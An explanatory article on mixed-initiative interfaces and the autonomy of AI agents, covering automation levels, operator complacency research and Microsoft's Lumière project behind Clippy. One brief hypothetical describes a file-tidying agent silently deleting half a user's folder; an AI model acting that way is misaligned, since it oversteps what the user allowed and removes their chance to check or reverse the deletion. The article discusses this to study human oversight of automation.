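# When a system should ask, act or defer: mixed-initiative interfaces and the autonomy of AI agents

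## What mixed initiative means and where the idea came from

A mixed-initiative system is one in which either the person or the software may take the next step in a shared task. The software can start something nobody asked for, and the person can interrupt or redirect it, so the designer needs a way to decide who acts next. The phrase dates from around 1970, when it was used to describe a program that taught geography. Anyone who builds or uses an AI agent, an AI system that can use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages, now faces the same problem.

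Suppose a user types "clean up my Downloads folder" to such an agent. The folder holds a few hundred files: installers for programs already installed, duplicate photos, a half-finished download, a scanned lease. The agent could immediately delete whatever looks like rubbish. It could ask a clarifying question to get a missing fact or preference, such as "Should I delete old files or sort them into subfolders?" It could make a permission request, which seeks approval for an action it has already specified, such as "May I delete these 43 installers?" It could wait until the download finishes or the user leaves a video call. It could delete the obvious duplicates and give the user a list of the doubtful files. Or it could do nothing, which is reasonable if the user seems to have entered the request in the wrong window.

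Writers on this subject use "defer" to mean both postponing an action and leaving the choice to the user, which causes a good deal of confusion. The Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz used the first sense in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), where he advised designers to weigh the costs and benefits of deferring an action to a less distracting moment. In research on medical classifiers, the word has the second sense, and a program that defers leaves the case to a clinician. An agent that postpones a deletion until six o'clock still carries it out then, perhaps with nobody watching, whereas an agent that hands over the decision lets the user choose whether to delete anything.

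### Expected utility

Much of the later research uses expected utility to choose among these options. The calculation requires a probability, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is (here, that the user wants a particular file gone). It also requires a utility for each possible outcome, which is a number for how good that outcome would be for the user. Horvitz also puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. To get an option's expected utility, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add the results.

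Take one old installer, and say the agent puts the probability that the user wants it gone at 0.9. Permanent deletion has a utility of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. Leaving the file alone is perfect if the user wanted to keep it (1) and mildly annoying otherwise (0.6), which gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. Deletion wins. Now take a PDF with a meaningless name, where the probability is only 0.5, and keep the utilities as they were. Deletion drops to 0.50, leaving the file rises to 0.80, and the agent should leave it. Two more options fit into the same scheme:

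| Option | Utility if the user wants the file gone | Utility if the user wants to keep it | Expected utility at 0.9 | Expected utility at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete permanently | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Leave alone | 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Move to the trash | 1 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Ask first | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Asking scores the same at any probability, assuming the user always answers correctly and the interruption is always the same minor inconvenience. It scores higher than either deleting or leaving the file when the agent is unsure, but lower than deleting when the agent is fairly sure. Moving the file to the trash scores highest in both cases, because after a wrong guess the user only has to restore the file.

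These numbers are invented, and the method's general weakness is that good numbers are hard to get. The arithmetic is easy, but somebody has to decide how bad an interruption or a lost file would be, and an agent's estimate of 0.9 is only useful if the agent is right about nine times in ten when it gives that estimate.

### A tutor that could take questions

Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the first known use of the term "mixed initiative" to Jaime Carbonell, who in 1970 described SCHOLAR, a teaching program that could hold a dialogue with a student about the geography of South America. In most teaching software of the time, an author wrote out each passage of text, each question and the expected answers, and the student could only respond. Carbonell instead stored facts in a semantic network, a web of linked concepts. One link might join Peru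 to Lima as its capital. SCHOLAR could use that link to generate the question "What is the capital of Peru?" and check the student's reply, or to answer the same question when the student asked it.

At first, "mixed initiative" meant only that both sides could ask and answer questions. It didn't involve taking action in the world, so if SCHOLAR asked a question at a bad moment, the student lost only a minute.

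Later definitions are broader, and Jiang and Arkin find no consensus among them. James Allen, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, described a flexible strategy in which each party contributes what it does best and, in the most general case, the parties negotiate their roles while they work. He was one of three essayists in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a 1999 magazine feature by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues. Marti Hearst, who wrote its introduction, added that each party should contribute at the most appropriate moment. Her example was AIDE, which helps a user explore a dataset in a statistics package by making suggestions and following the user's guidance about what to do next.

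Jiang and Arkin's own test, written for robots, is stricter: each member of the team must have the authority to take control from the other. Many systems described as mixed-initiative fail this test because the operator can override the robot but the robot can never take over from the operator. The test is probably too strict for office software, since few people want a file manager that can overrule them.

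### Kinds of initiative in a conversation

Allen also proposed levels of mixed initiative. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) see the influence of Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten-level scale of automation (1978) in these levels. In *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation*, Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones (2002) illustrate three such levels, mostly with a pizza company's automated telephone line.

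The most basic form of mixed initiative is unsolicited reporting, where one party offers information out of turn. Suppose a system asks what size of pizza a caller would like, and he replies that he wants sausage. A mixed-initiative system records the topping, asks about the size again, and later skips the question about toppings, whereas a rigid program would stall or repeat itself. The caller held the initiative for only one turn. An AI agent does the same if it mentions, while tidying the Downloads folder, that the disk is almost full.

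At the next level, one party opens a subdialogue, a short exchange inside the main one. For example, when the telephone system can't interpret a reply, it asks the caller to clarify before it goes on with the order. The agent's question about whether to delete or sort also opens a subdialogue.

In negotiated initiative, the parties discuss who should lead. Ramakrishnan and colleagues illustrate this with a married couple from an O. Henry story. Each has exciting news, and the husband asks his wife whether she wants to go first. Similarly, an agent might offer to sort the photos while the user goes through the documents, or the other way round.

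A caller ordering a pizza has three facts to supply (size, topping and crust) and may give them in one, two or three utterances. Ramakrishnan and colleagues count 13 possible sequences, ignoring word order within an utterance, and the system keeps the initiative throughout in only one of them. They also endorse David Novick and Stephen Sutton's earlier point that out-of-turn contributions must be unanticipated. Taking turns in a fixed order is therefore not enough to make the initiative mixed.

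All of this concerns who may speak and when, but leading a conversation is different from controlling a task. The meanings of "initiative" that Jiang and Arkin collect from earlier research include both control over the flow of a conversation and the exercise of power to perform a task. An agent that asks ten questions in a row leads the conversation, while the user still makes every decision about the files. If the agent instead empties half the folder without saying anything, it takes control of the task.

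### The debate of 1997

By 1997 the makers of everyday software had to decide whether their programs should act or wait for instructions. Two prominent researchers, Shneiderman and Maes, debated the question in public that year, at a conference on intelligent interfaces in January and again in March at CHI, the large annual conference on human-computer interaction. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debate.

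Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. The user performs each operation by pointing at visible objects, sees the effect within about a tenth of a second, and can reverse it. The software starts nothing itself. His best example was a chart of 4,700 cases from Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice that plotted each young offender's age against the number of days the department took to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and far more cases than expected took longer. The chart also contained some odd lines of points that his team took for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found a set of drug arrests from a single county, all brought in on one day and given treatment plans at the same time. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person would notice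 in such a chart.

That argument is weaker now that a model can search a table for patterns nobody named beforehand. Shneiderman's argument about responsibility has held up better. He said that people who understand the display and control what happens are willing to answer for the result, whereas talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" encourages everyone to blame the computer for failures that a programmer or an operator caused. During the CHI debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague was taking pictures with it, and almost all of them came out blurred because the camera focused on the centre of the frame, where there was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera. He thought some might also belong to the photographer and to the manufacturer, whose design gave too little feedback.

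Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, used "software agent" to mean a program that knows an individual user's habits and interests, adapts as they change, takes the initiative, and keeps running while the user does other things. She argued that the conditions that suited direct manipulation no longer held. Twenty years earlier, everything on a computer was where its one user had put it. By then the Web was vast and disorderly and changed by the hour, most of its new users had no training, and users had more and more to keep track of. She expected them to delegate tasks to agents, as overloaded people delegate to other people.

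Her strongest reply to Shneiderman was that better interfaces would not remove the wish to delegate. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she said, she still would not repair it. She accepted that delegating meant giving up control over details, as one does with a mechanic, as long as the job came out more or less right. Kasbah, one of her group's systems, let users delegate in this way. A student could tell a Kasbah agent to sell a second-hand CD, ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9, take up to two months, and hold the price until near the end. The agent then haggled within those limits without further supervision.

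The two agreed on more than the event's title suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. She sketched a version of Shneiderman's own film-browsing program in which an agent would highlight the parts of the display likely to interest a particular viewer. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts, provided the adaptation stays out of sight, like the engine management in a car, and the user can still predict what the controls will do. Neither saw much need for on-screen cartoon characters. Maes thought they disagreed partly because they studied different people. His examples involved professionals with well-organised data, and hers involved casual users of the Web.

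Then a member of the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, where time is short and people make mistakes. Shneiderman cited Sheridan's work on supervising automated plants and aircraft, and warned that operators who cannot predict what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it might have helped. Maes answered that she had deliberately chosen tasks where an error does little harm, such as recommending web pages, because she believed it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing.

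Her candid answer shows how much the debate left unsettled. In terms of expected utility, Maes had picked cases where a wrong action is almost as good as no action, so an agent can act on weak evidence. Shneiderman's insistence on reversible operations also limits the harm from mistakes, in this case the user's own, and reversibility is also why the trash ranks ahead of permanent deletion in the table above. Neither approach covers the Downloads folder, where the user has plainly delegated the job, some mistakes would be serious, and the agent's confidence varies from file to file. The two had agreed on good general requirements for that situation (understanding, control, and a way around the agent), but they had no rule for when the software should go ahead.

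Horvitz started from this debate two years later. He complained that interface agents guessed badly at what users wanted, acted at poor moments, and gave too little weight to the benefits and drawbacks of acting. His answer, in a calendar assistant named LookOut, was to compare the expected utility of acting with that of not acting in each case.

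## Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation

Control engineers had worked for decades on the problem behind the 1997 debate's question about cockpits. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied how people supervise machines that partly run themselves, including seabed robots in some of his early work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people can control such robots from a distance. They also listed ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer, from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the person. Other fields also began ranking automation by level. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, has its own table of levels, from high to low.

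### Working on the seabed

A teleoperator is a vehicle with sensors, and often a mechanical arm, that a person controls from a distance. Teleoperators were appealing in the 1970s because human divers were close to their limits in depth and skill, and the death rate among commercial divers in the North Sea was alarming. A submersible with a crew needed a pressure hull and life support, which made it much more expensive than the same vehicle without one. A fully independent robot might have been better still, but nobody knew how to build one, and many undersea jobs were different every time, so engineers couldn't program them in advance.

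One difficulty with remote control was delay. A vehicle on a cable receives commands almost at once, but one without a cable has to communicate by sound, because radio waves hardly penetrate seawater. Sound travels through water at only about 1,500 metres a second, so a command takes two seconds to reach a vehicle three kilometres away, and the picture of the result takes two more to come back. The link also carries little data, so the operator sees a slow series of still images and keeps correcting for a position the vehicle has already left. As one remedy, Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* proposed laying a prediction over the slow video. In simulation experiments, this gave good control in conditions where steering was otherwise nearly impossible.

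The other remedy was supervisory control, in which a computer controlled short stretches of work while a person watched and stepped in when necessary. T. L. Brooks was building such a system, SUPERMAN, for his thesis in the same MIT laboratory. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator placed the mechanical arm on the nut, recorded the position and pressed buttons to enter a series of commands. The arm gripped the nut, turned it by 180 degrees and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm moved back, let go and started again. Otherwise, the nut was free and the program stopped.

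The operator could take over at any moment by moving the control stick or pressing a stop button. But the stick and the distant arm might be in different positions by then, and the system had to resolve the mismatch before the operator regained control.

### The ten levels

The summary below uses the version of the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), because later writers usually quote that one.

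| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Every decision and every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Following the suggestion or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
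| 6 | Acts automatically after a limited time | Vetoing the action within that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Remembering to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Reading whatever arrives |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

Suppose the computer on an undersea vehicle finds a corroded bolt that it could cut. At level 4 it recommends cutting the bolt. At level 5 it asks the operator for permission and cuts only if the operator approves, as a coding agent does when it asks before running a command. At level 6 it announces that it will cut in thirty seconds unless the operator objects, and at level 7 it cuts the bolt and then tells the operator.

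When approval is replaced by a veto, the computer goes ahead if the operator doesn't respond, instead of waiting. Suppose the computer proposes 100 cuts, of which 95 are right, and the operator has time to review only half of them but judges those correctly. If every cut needs approval, the computer makes no wrong cuts but leaves about half of the good ones undone. If the operator has only a veto, all 95 good cuts go ahead, along with two or three bad ones. Which is better depends on how much damage a wrong cut does compared with a delay.

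From level 7 to level 9, the computer's power to act stays the same, and the levels differ only in how much it tells the person about its actions. The scale therefore combines who decides with who is informed, although a designer can set these separately. Software could ask for approval before every action and still keep no record of what it did, and none of the ten levels describes that.

### Four functions, each with its own level

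The ten levels also cover only how a person and a computer choose an action and carry it out, not how either first notices that there is a choice to make. Sheridan helped to fill this gap in the 2000 paper with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, which divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

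Take a hospital patient who receives morphine through a pump after an operation. Too much morphine slows the breathing and can kill. A hospital might automate the work like this:

| Function | What happens | Possible level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors measure breathing and blood oxygen | Fully automatic |
| Analysing it | Software combines the readings and estimates the danger | High, with the raw readings visible to the nurse |
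| Choosing an action | Someone decides whether to lower the dose, pause the pump or wait | Moderate: the software suggests and the nurse approves |
| Carrying it out | The pump changes its flow | Fully automatic once someone has chosen |

The level of automation for one task in a system is largely independent of the level for another. A hospital could have software make the whole diagnosis and a physician choose the treatment, or the reverse. A single number for the whole system would not distinguish these two arrangements.

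Parasuraman and colleagues proposed choosing among such designs by looking first at their effect on the operator. The designer picks a tentative level of automation for each function and considers how it will change the operator's mental workload, awareness of the situation, vigilance and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, revises the levels, and repeats the process. The procedure gives no formula for weighing, say, a lighter workload against a loss of skill.

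For the morphine pump, the consequences of mistakes change the answer in the third row. A needless pause leaves the patient in some pain until a nurse arrives, but a pause that waits for approval may come too late if the nurse is with another patient. So it makes sense to let the software pause the pump by itself and then alert the nurse, but to require approval before it restarts the pump or raises the dose. These actions all belong to the function of choosing an action, so the level of automation may have to differ between actions as well as between functions. Similarly, the file-tidying agent should treat permanent deletion differently from moving files to the trash.

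### The person left to watch

Most of these designs leave somebody to supervise the machine and step in if it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this job is often impossible. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to remove them, but still leaves them the tasks that the designer can't work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator carry them out.

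One of those duties is to take over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can change the output of a process smoothly with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a novice again. In an emergency, the plant is already behaving oddly and requires unusual actions, so the operator needs more than average skill at a time when his own has faded.

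Knowledge of the process also fades, and operators need some of it to be current. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from a computer has not had that time. She also warned that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that the next generation would never have learned that skill.

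The operator's other duty is monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator can't check its decisions in real time. At most, he can judge whether they look acceptable, which relies on the same human judgement the company thought was not good enough.

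Operators sometimes dealt with the problem themselves. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Her remedies depend on how quickly things go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do so automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough, and where a reliable one is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. If there is more time, operators can practise by running the process by hand for part of each shift or on a simulator. Training has to cover general strategies because unforeseen faults can't be simulated. She added that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. The systems that fail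 least often may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge's five-page paper reports no experiment of her own. It draws on earlier studies and her knowledge of particular plants, and it is persuasive mostly because of its reasoning.

### Measuring complacency

Ten years later Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested part of the argument. Forty people used a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

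After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. The steadiness made them stop checking. This result is slightly strange because it seems to give designers a reason to make automation erratic. Bainbridge had already advised against deliberately raising a computer's failure rate, since operators would then stop trusting it.

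Another result qualifies her claim about monitoring. When participants had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. Over half-hour sessions, then, divided attention did more harm than boredom. This is little reassurance when automation is installed so that people can do something else at the same time, because their attention will be divided.

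In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also discussed automation bias, the tendency to miss a problem because a decision aid didn't point it out, or to follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. Having a second person check the first may therefore add less safety than one would hope. Later sections return to this problem in coding agents, whose users approve most of the requests they see.

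### What happens as automation increases

The simulator study varied how reliable the automation was, but not how much of the job it did. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, with Wickens, Manzey and Huiyang Li, combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a design as more automated if it had a higher level of automation within a function or extended to a later function, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

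Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the designs by degree of automation and again by results, and treated two designs as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings. It is +1 if the rankings match completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there is no relation.

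| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance after a breakdown. The team called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the farther it falls. The result for workload is weak because it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and in two experiments participants felt that the more automated designs were considerably more work.

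The team also analysed six experiments separately, in which the more automated design went beyond analysing information to choosing an action. In these, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team suggested that people who still choose actions themselves understand the situation better. They concluded that operators who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

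The advice is sensible, but the rank correlation of −0.90 rests on thin evidence. Judging by the results for each experiment, only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. Of the full set of 18, 14 used students as participants and only three used experts. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much worse anyone became, so a designer can't use it to decide whether faster routine work is worth a slower recovery. The evidence is good enough to show the direction of the trade-off, but much weaker on its size and on exactly where it becomes steep.

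Onnasch's team found no level of automation below which the benefits came without a drawback. Each increase seemed to add some risk if the machine failed. This also counts against a popular compromise, suggested by some earlier researchers, of using a medium level of automation to relieve operators while keeping them involved.

Recent writers still rely on this result. Johnson (2025), in a research agenda for industrial systems, describes the trade-off as clear. For driving, however, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with a poor level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. A driver whose workload hasn't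 changed may still be looking away from the road, so workload alone is a poor guide to whether someone is ready to take over.

### The dispute over level scales

By the time the meta-analysis appeared, several critics had rejected levels as a way to think about automation. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using them. It argued that levels focus attention on the computer, although the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together. A mission also has several phases, and the right division of work in one may be wrong in the next.

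Jeffrey Bradshaw and three colleagues went further in 2013 and put levels of autonomy on a list of "deadly myths" about autonomous systems. They argued that a level describes a machine only in a particular situation. An undersea vehicle that follows a pipe unaided in still water, for example, may need constant help in a strong current. They also denied that a higher level means a more capable or more useful machine. The rows for levels 7 to 9 support their view, since the computer can do everything at level 7 that it can do at level 9.

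In 2020, Shneiderman called the single scale from full human control to full automation "mind-limiting", because it implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He proposed separate axes for human control and automation, and urged designers to aim for high levels of both. An airbag is highly automated and gives the person no control when it opens, while a piano gives the player full control and has no automation. A modern digital camera is high on both axes, because the software sets the focus and exposure while the photographer frames the picture, picks the moment and can override the settings.

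The camera example shows that a single scale can't describe a whole device, but it is a weaker objection to using the ten levels to describe one decision. When setting the focus, the software either waits for approval, goes ahead unless the photographer objects, or goes ahead regardless. These options exclude one another, and giving the software more freedom leaves the photographer with less control. Much of the disagreement about the levels disappears once both sides specify whether they mean a device or a decision.

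Defenders can also point out that the four-function model, published in 2000, had no single number, long before most of these objections were made. But as Onnasch's team acknowledged, that model provides no way to tell whether a design that automates analysis completely is more automated overall than one that automates a little of both analysis and choice. None of the 18 experiments made such a comparison, so the problem didn't affect their results, but a designer may well have to decide between two such designs.

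The more serious objection is that laboratory results may not predict what happens at work. David Kaber, a human factors researcher whose experiments were among the 18, questioned both the evidence behind the models and their usefulness to designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others would address some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning mostly sided with Kaber. They were frustrated by the gap between what the models predict and what people do in complex systems, and wanted researchers to stop using artificial tasks and study the problems that designers of real systems face.

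The critics have the stronger case on prediction, because so few of the experiments involved experts. Someone who doubts the predictions can still use the scale to specify, for each action, who makes the final decision and what happens if nobody answers. A recent proposal for AI agents does something similar, but it describes five roles for the user, from operator to observer, instead of ten levels of what the machine does.

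## Lumière and the Microsoft Office Assistant

Scales of automation describe who makes a decision, but not how the computer finds out what the person is trying to do. Operators of undersea machines communicated this by entering commands. To offer useful help, a spreadsheet program has to infer what the user wants, and whether they want help at all, from clicks and keystrokes alone.

In 1993 a group at Microsoft Research began building software that used probabilities to make this guess. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), first published in 1998, describes the group's prototype for Excel and its connection to the Office Assistant, the animated helper in Office 97. The Assistant's default character was a paperclip officially named Clippit, but nearly everyone called it Clippy.

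### Experts behind the screen

The team first checked whether people could do the job by running "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software. Users with varying experience of Excel worked through a set of tasks, believing that an experimental help system was tracking them. An expert in a separate room, who didn't know the tasks, watched a copy of the user's screen and typed advice that appeared on a second monitor beside the user.

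The experts could work out what users were trying to do, but they found it hard and were typically unsure. Bad advice did harm because users read it carefully and often started experimenting with the features it mentioned. The expert then took this as confirmation and sent more advice in the same wrong direction. Any program that learns from what users do next can make the same mistake, because its own suggestion may have caused the action. With practice, the experts offered advice more cautiously, broke it into small steps and made it conditional ("if you are trying to do x").

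The team also learned from the studies which behaviour suggested that a user needed help. These users searched through several menus, paused suddenly after a burst of activity, undid what they had just done, or closed a dialog box soon after opening it. Some used a slower method when a shortcut existed.

Excel didn't report any of this in a usable form, so its developers made a special version that reported some mouse and keyboard actions, the menus and dialog boxes a user opened, and the objects a user selected. The researchers then wrote a small language for combining these raw events into meaningful ones, such as "the user scrolled and then did nothing for at least *t* seconds". The language could also scale time to a user's usual pace, so that a slow worker's ordinary gaps wouldn't count as pauses.

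### Working backwards from an action

A Bayesian network connects uncertain facts with arrows and gives the probability of each fact for every combination of the facts that point to it. In one small network from the Lumière paper, the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect whether the user needs help. A user who needs help is more likely to pause and to search through the menus, but a distraction also makes a pause more likely.

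The program observes the search and has to reason backwards to the need. Bayes' rule does this:

P(need | action) = P(action | need) × P(need) ÷ P(action)

The paper gives no probabilities, so these numbers are invented. Suppose that 10% of Excel users need help with charts at a given moment. This is the prior, the estimate before any evidence. One user then selects a block of numbers and opens several menus without choosing anything. Suppose that 40% of users who need help with charts would do this, but only 5% of the others. Of 1,000 users, 100 need the help and 40 of them do this, as do 45 of the other 900. So 40 of the 85 users who do this need help with charts, which makes the new estimate, the posterior, 47%.

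The search is eight times as common among users who need help as among those who don't, but the second group is so much larger that this user probably doesn't need help. A program that offered help after every such search would be wrong more than half the time.

Now the user pauses. If a pause is twice as common among users who need help as among those who don't, the odds go from 40:45 to 80:45 and the estimate rises to 64%. This assumes that pausing and searching are otherwise unrelated. But if the program had detected that the user had just answered the phone, the call would explain the pause, and the estimate would stay near 47%.

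Evidence also goes out of date, since a user who was struggling with a chart may have moved on to printing. A full model of how one goal leads to the next would have been much more complex, so the team used an approximation. For some observations, experts chose how long the evidence kept its full strength and how quickly it faded afterwards. As the evidence fades, its probabilities move towards the values for not having observed the action at all. In the chart example, 0.40 moves towards 0.60 and 0.05 towards 0.95. Suppose the search keeps its full strength for five further actions and then covers half the remaining distance every ten:

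| Actions since the search | Probability if the user needs chart help | Probability if not | Estimate that the user needs chart help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 47% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Very many | 0.60 | 0.95 | 7% |

After 15 actions the search no longer affects the estimate. Much later the estimate is slightly below the prior, because a user who hasn't searched recently is a little less likely than average to need help.

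### How the prototype offered help

The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems and recognised about 600 terms in typed questions. When the user asked a question, it combined evidence from the words with evidence from the user's recent actions. It also recorded which tasks the user had completed and which help topics the user had read, and adjusted its estimates to the user's skill.

It separately estimated the probability that the user would like help at that moment. When this probability passed a threshold, a small window opened with a suggestion. In one demonstration, this happened after a user had searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. The window had a "volume control", a slider that raised or lowered the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it closed with a brief apology, and the program offered no more help until its list of likely topics changed.

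The team also experimented with setting the threshold by weighing costs and benefits, an approach Horvitz later developed in LookOut. They reported no trial of how users reacted to the unsolicited suggestions.

### What reached Office 97

The popular story is that Clippy was an early AI that kept guessing wrong about when people needed help. The original abstract of the Lumière paper may have encouraged this, since it calls the prototypes "the basis for the Office Assistant". The abstract on Microsoft's own page for *The Lumiere Project* is more careful and calls them the basis for "components of" the Assistant. The body of the paper lists the differences:

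| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office 97 Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each application |
| Evidence from actions | Combinations of events over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with recent actions | Analysed separately |
| Record of the user's skill | Kept between sessions | None |
| Bayesian estimate of when to offer help | Used | Not used |

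Microsoft shipped the Bayesian analysis, but it ran only when the user asked for help. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, gave an example in *More about learning from the past*, a Microsoft blog post for prospective recruits. If someone clicked Print, cancelled, clicked Print again and then clicked on the Assistant, the Assistant should suggest help with printing. The analysis of typed questions had already appeared in Office 95.

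On his website's *Lumiere Project* page, Horvitz writes that the Office team put "a relatively simple rule-based system" on top of the Bayesian one to bring up uninvited tips. He adds that his group worried about distraction when it heard of the plan. The Economist's *In praise of Bayes* (2000) also reports that the Assistant used Bayesian methods when the user called it, and something else to decide when to pop up. The article cites Horvitz, so it may not be independent confirmation.

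Sinofsky tells the product team's side in *Hardcore Software*, his online memoir. He resented a Microsoft researcher's complaint to The Economist that Office hadn't used enough of the technology, since "it was as much their work as our work". He also says that the AI approach proved inadequate for deciding when to step in, which is hard to reconcile with Horvitz's account. But his description of the most notorious tip, which he calls "really the mistake", supports Horvitz, because the tip followed a fixed rule that involved no probability. If a user opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant displayed a message that the user seemed to be writing a letter.

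According to *Bob and Beyond* (Trower, 2010), an insider's recollection, the Office team based the character on code from Microsoft Bob, a failed 1995 product in which cartoon figures guided home users around the computer. Horvitz's group had also animated a character in the early days of Lumière, so the researchers weren't opposed to using one.

### Why people disliked it

Fortune (2016) describes the paperclip as "almost universally reviled" and reports that Microsoft disabled it by default in 2001. The description slightly overstates the hostility, since Sinofsky's team kept receiving letters from people who loved the paperclip, but the feature clearly failed.

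Sinofsky partly blames poor inference. He argues that, with so many commands in Office, the software faced too many possible decisions at any moment to be truly helpful. This is plausible, particularly because the shipped version had less evidence than the prototype and many more goals to choose between. But poor inference doesn't explain the letter tip, because someone who types "Dear" and a name is almost certainly writing a letter.

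The Lumière paper's distinction between goals and needs fits this case better. A goal is the task the user is working on, and a need is information or an automated action that would make the task quicker or easier. The letter rule detected the goal but not the need. Suppose that 99% of people who set off the tip are writing a letter, but only one in twenty of them wants help with it. The offer is then unwelcome about 95% of the time, and better letter detection would hardly change that. Those who accepted didn't gain much either. According to Sinofsky, they got an "incredibly complicated wizard" with many options, most of which nobody used.

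There is better evidence that the Assistant interrupted people without taking the disruption into account. The Wizard of Oz studies had already shown that unsolicited advice could divert users from what they were doing. Trower recalls that after installation the Assistant blocked the application until the user acknowledged it, and that it often reappeared uninvited however hard people tried to dismiss it. A reader commented under his article that on slow college computers the disk would grind and the machine would stop responding while the animation loaded. Both accounts are recollections, not measurements, but they are consistent with each other and with Horvitz's stated worry.

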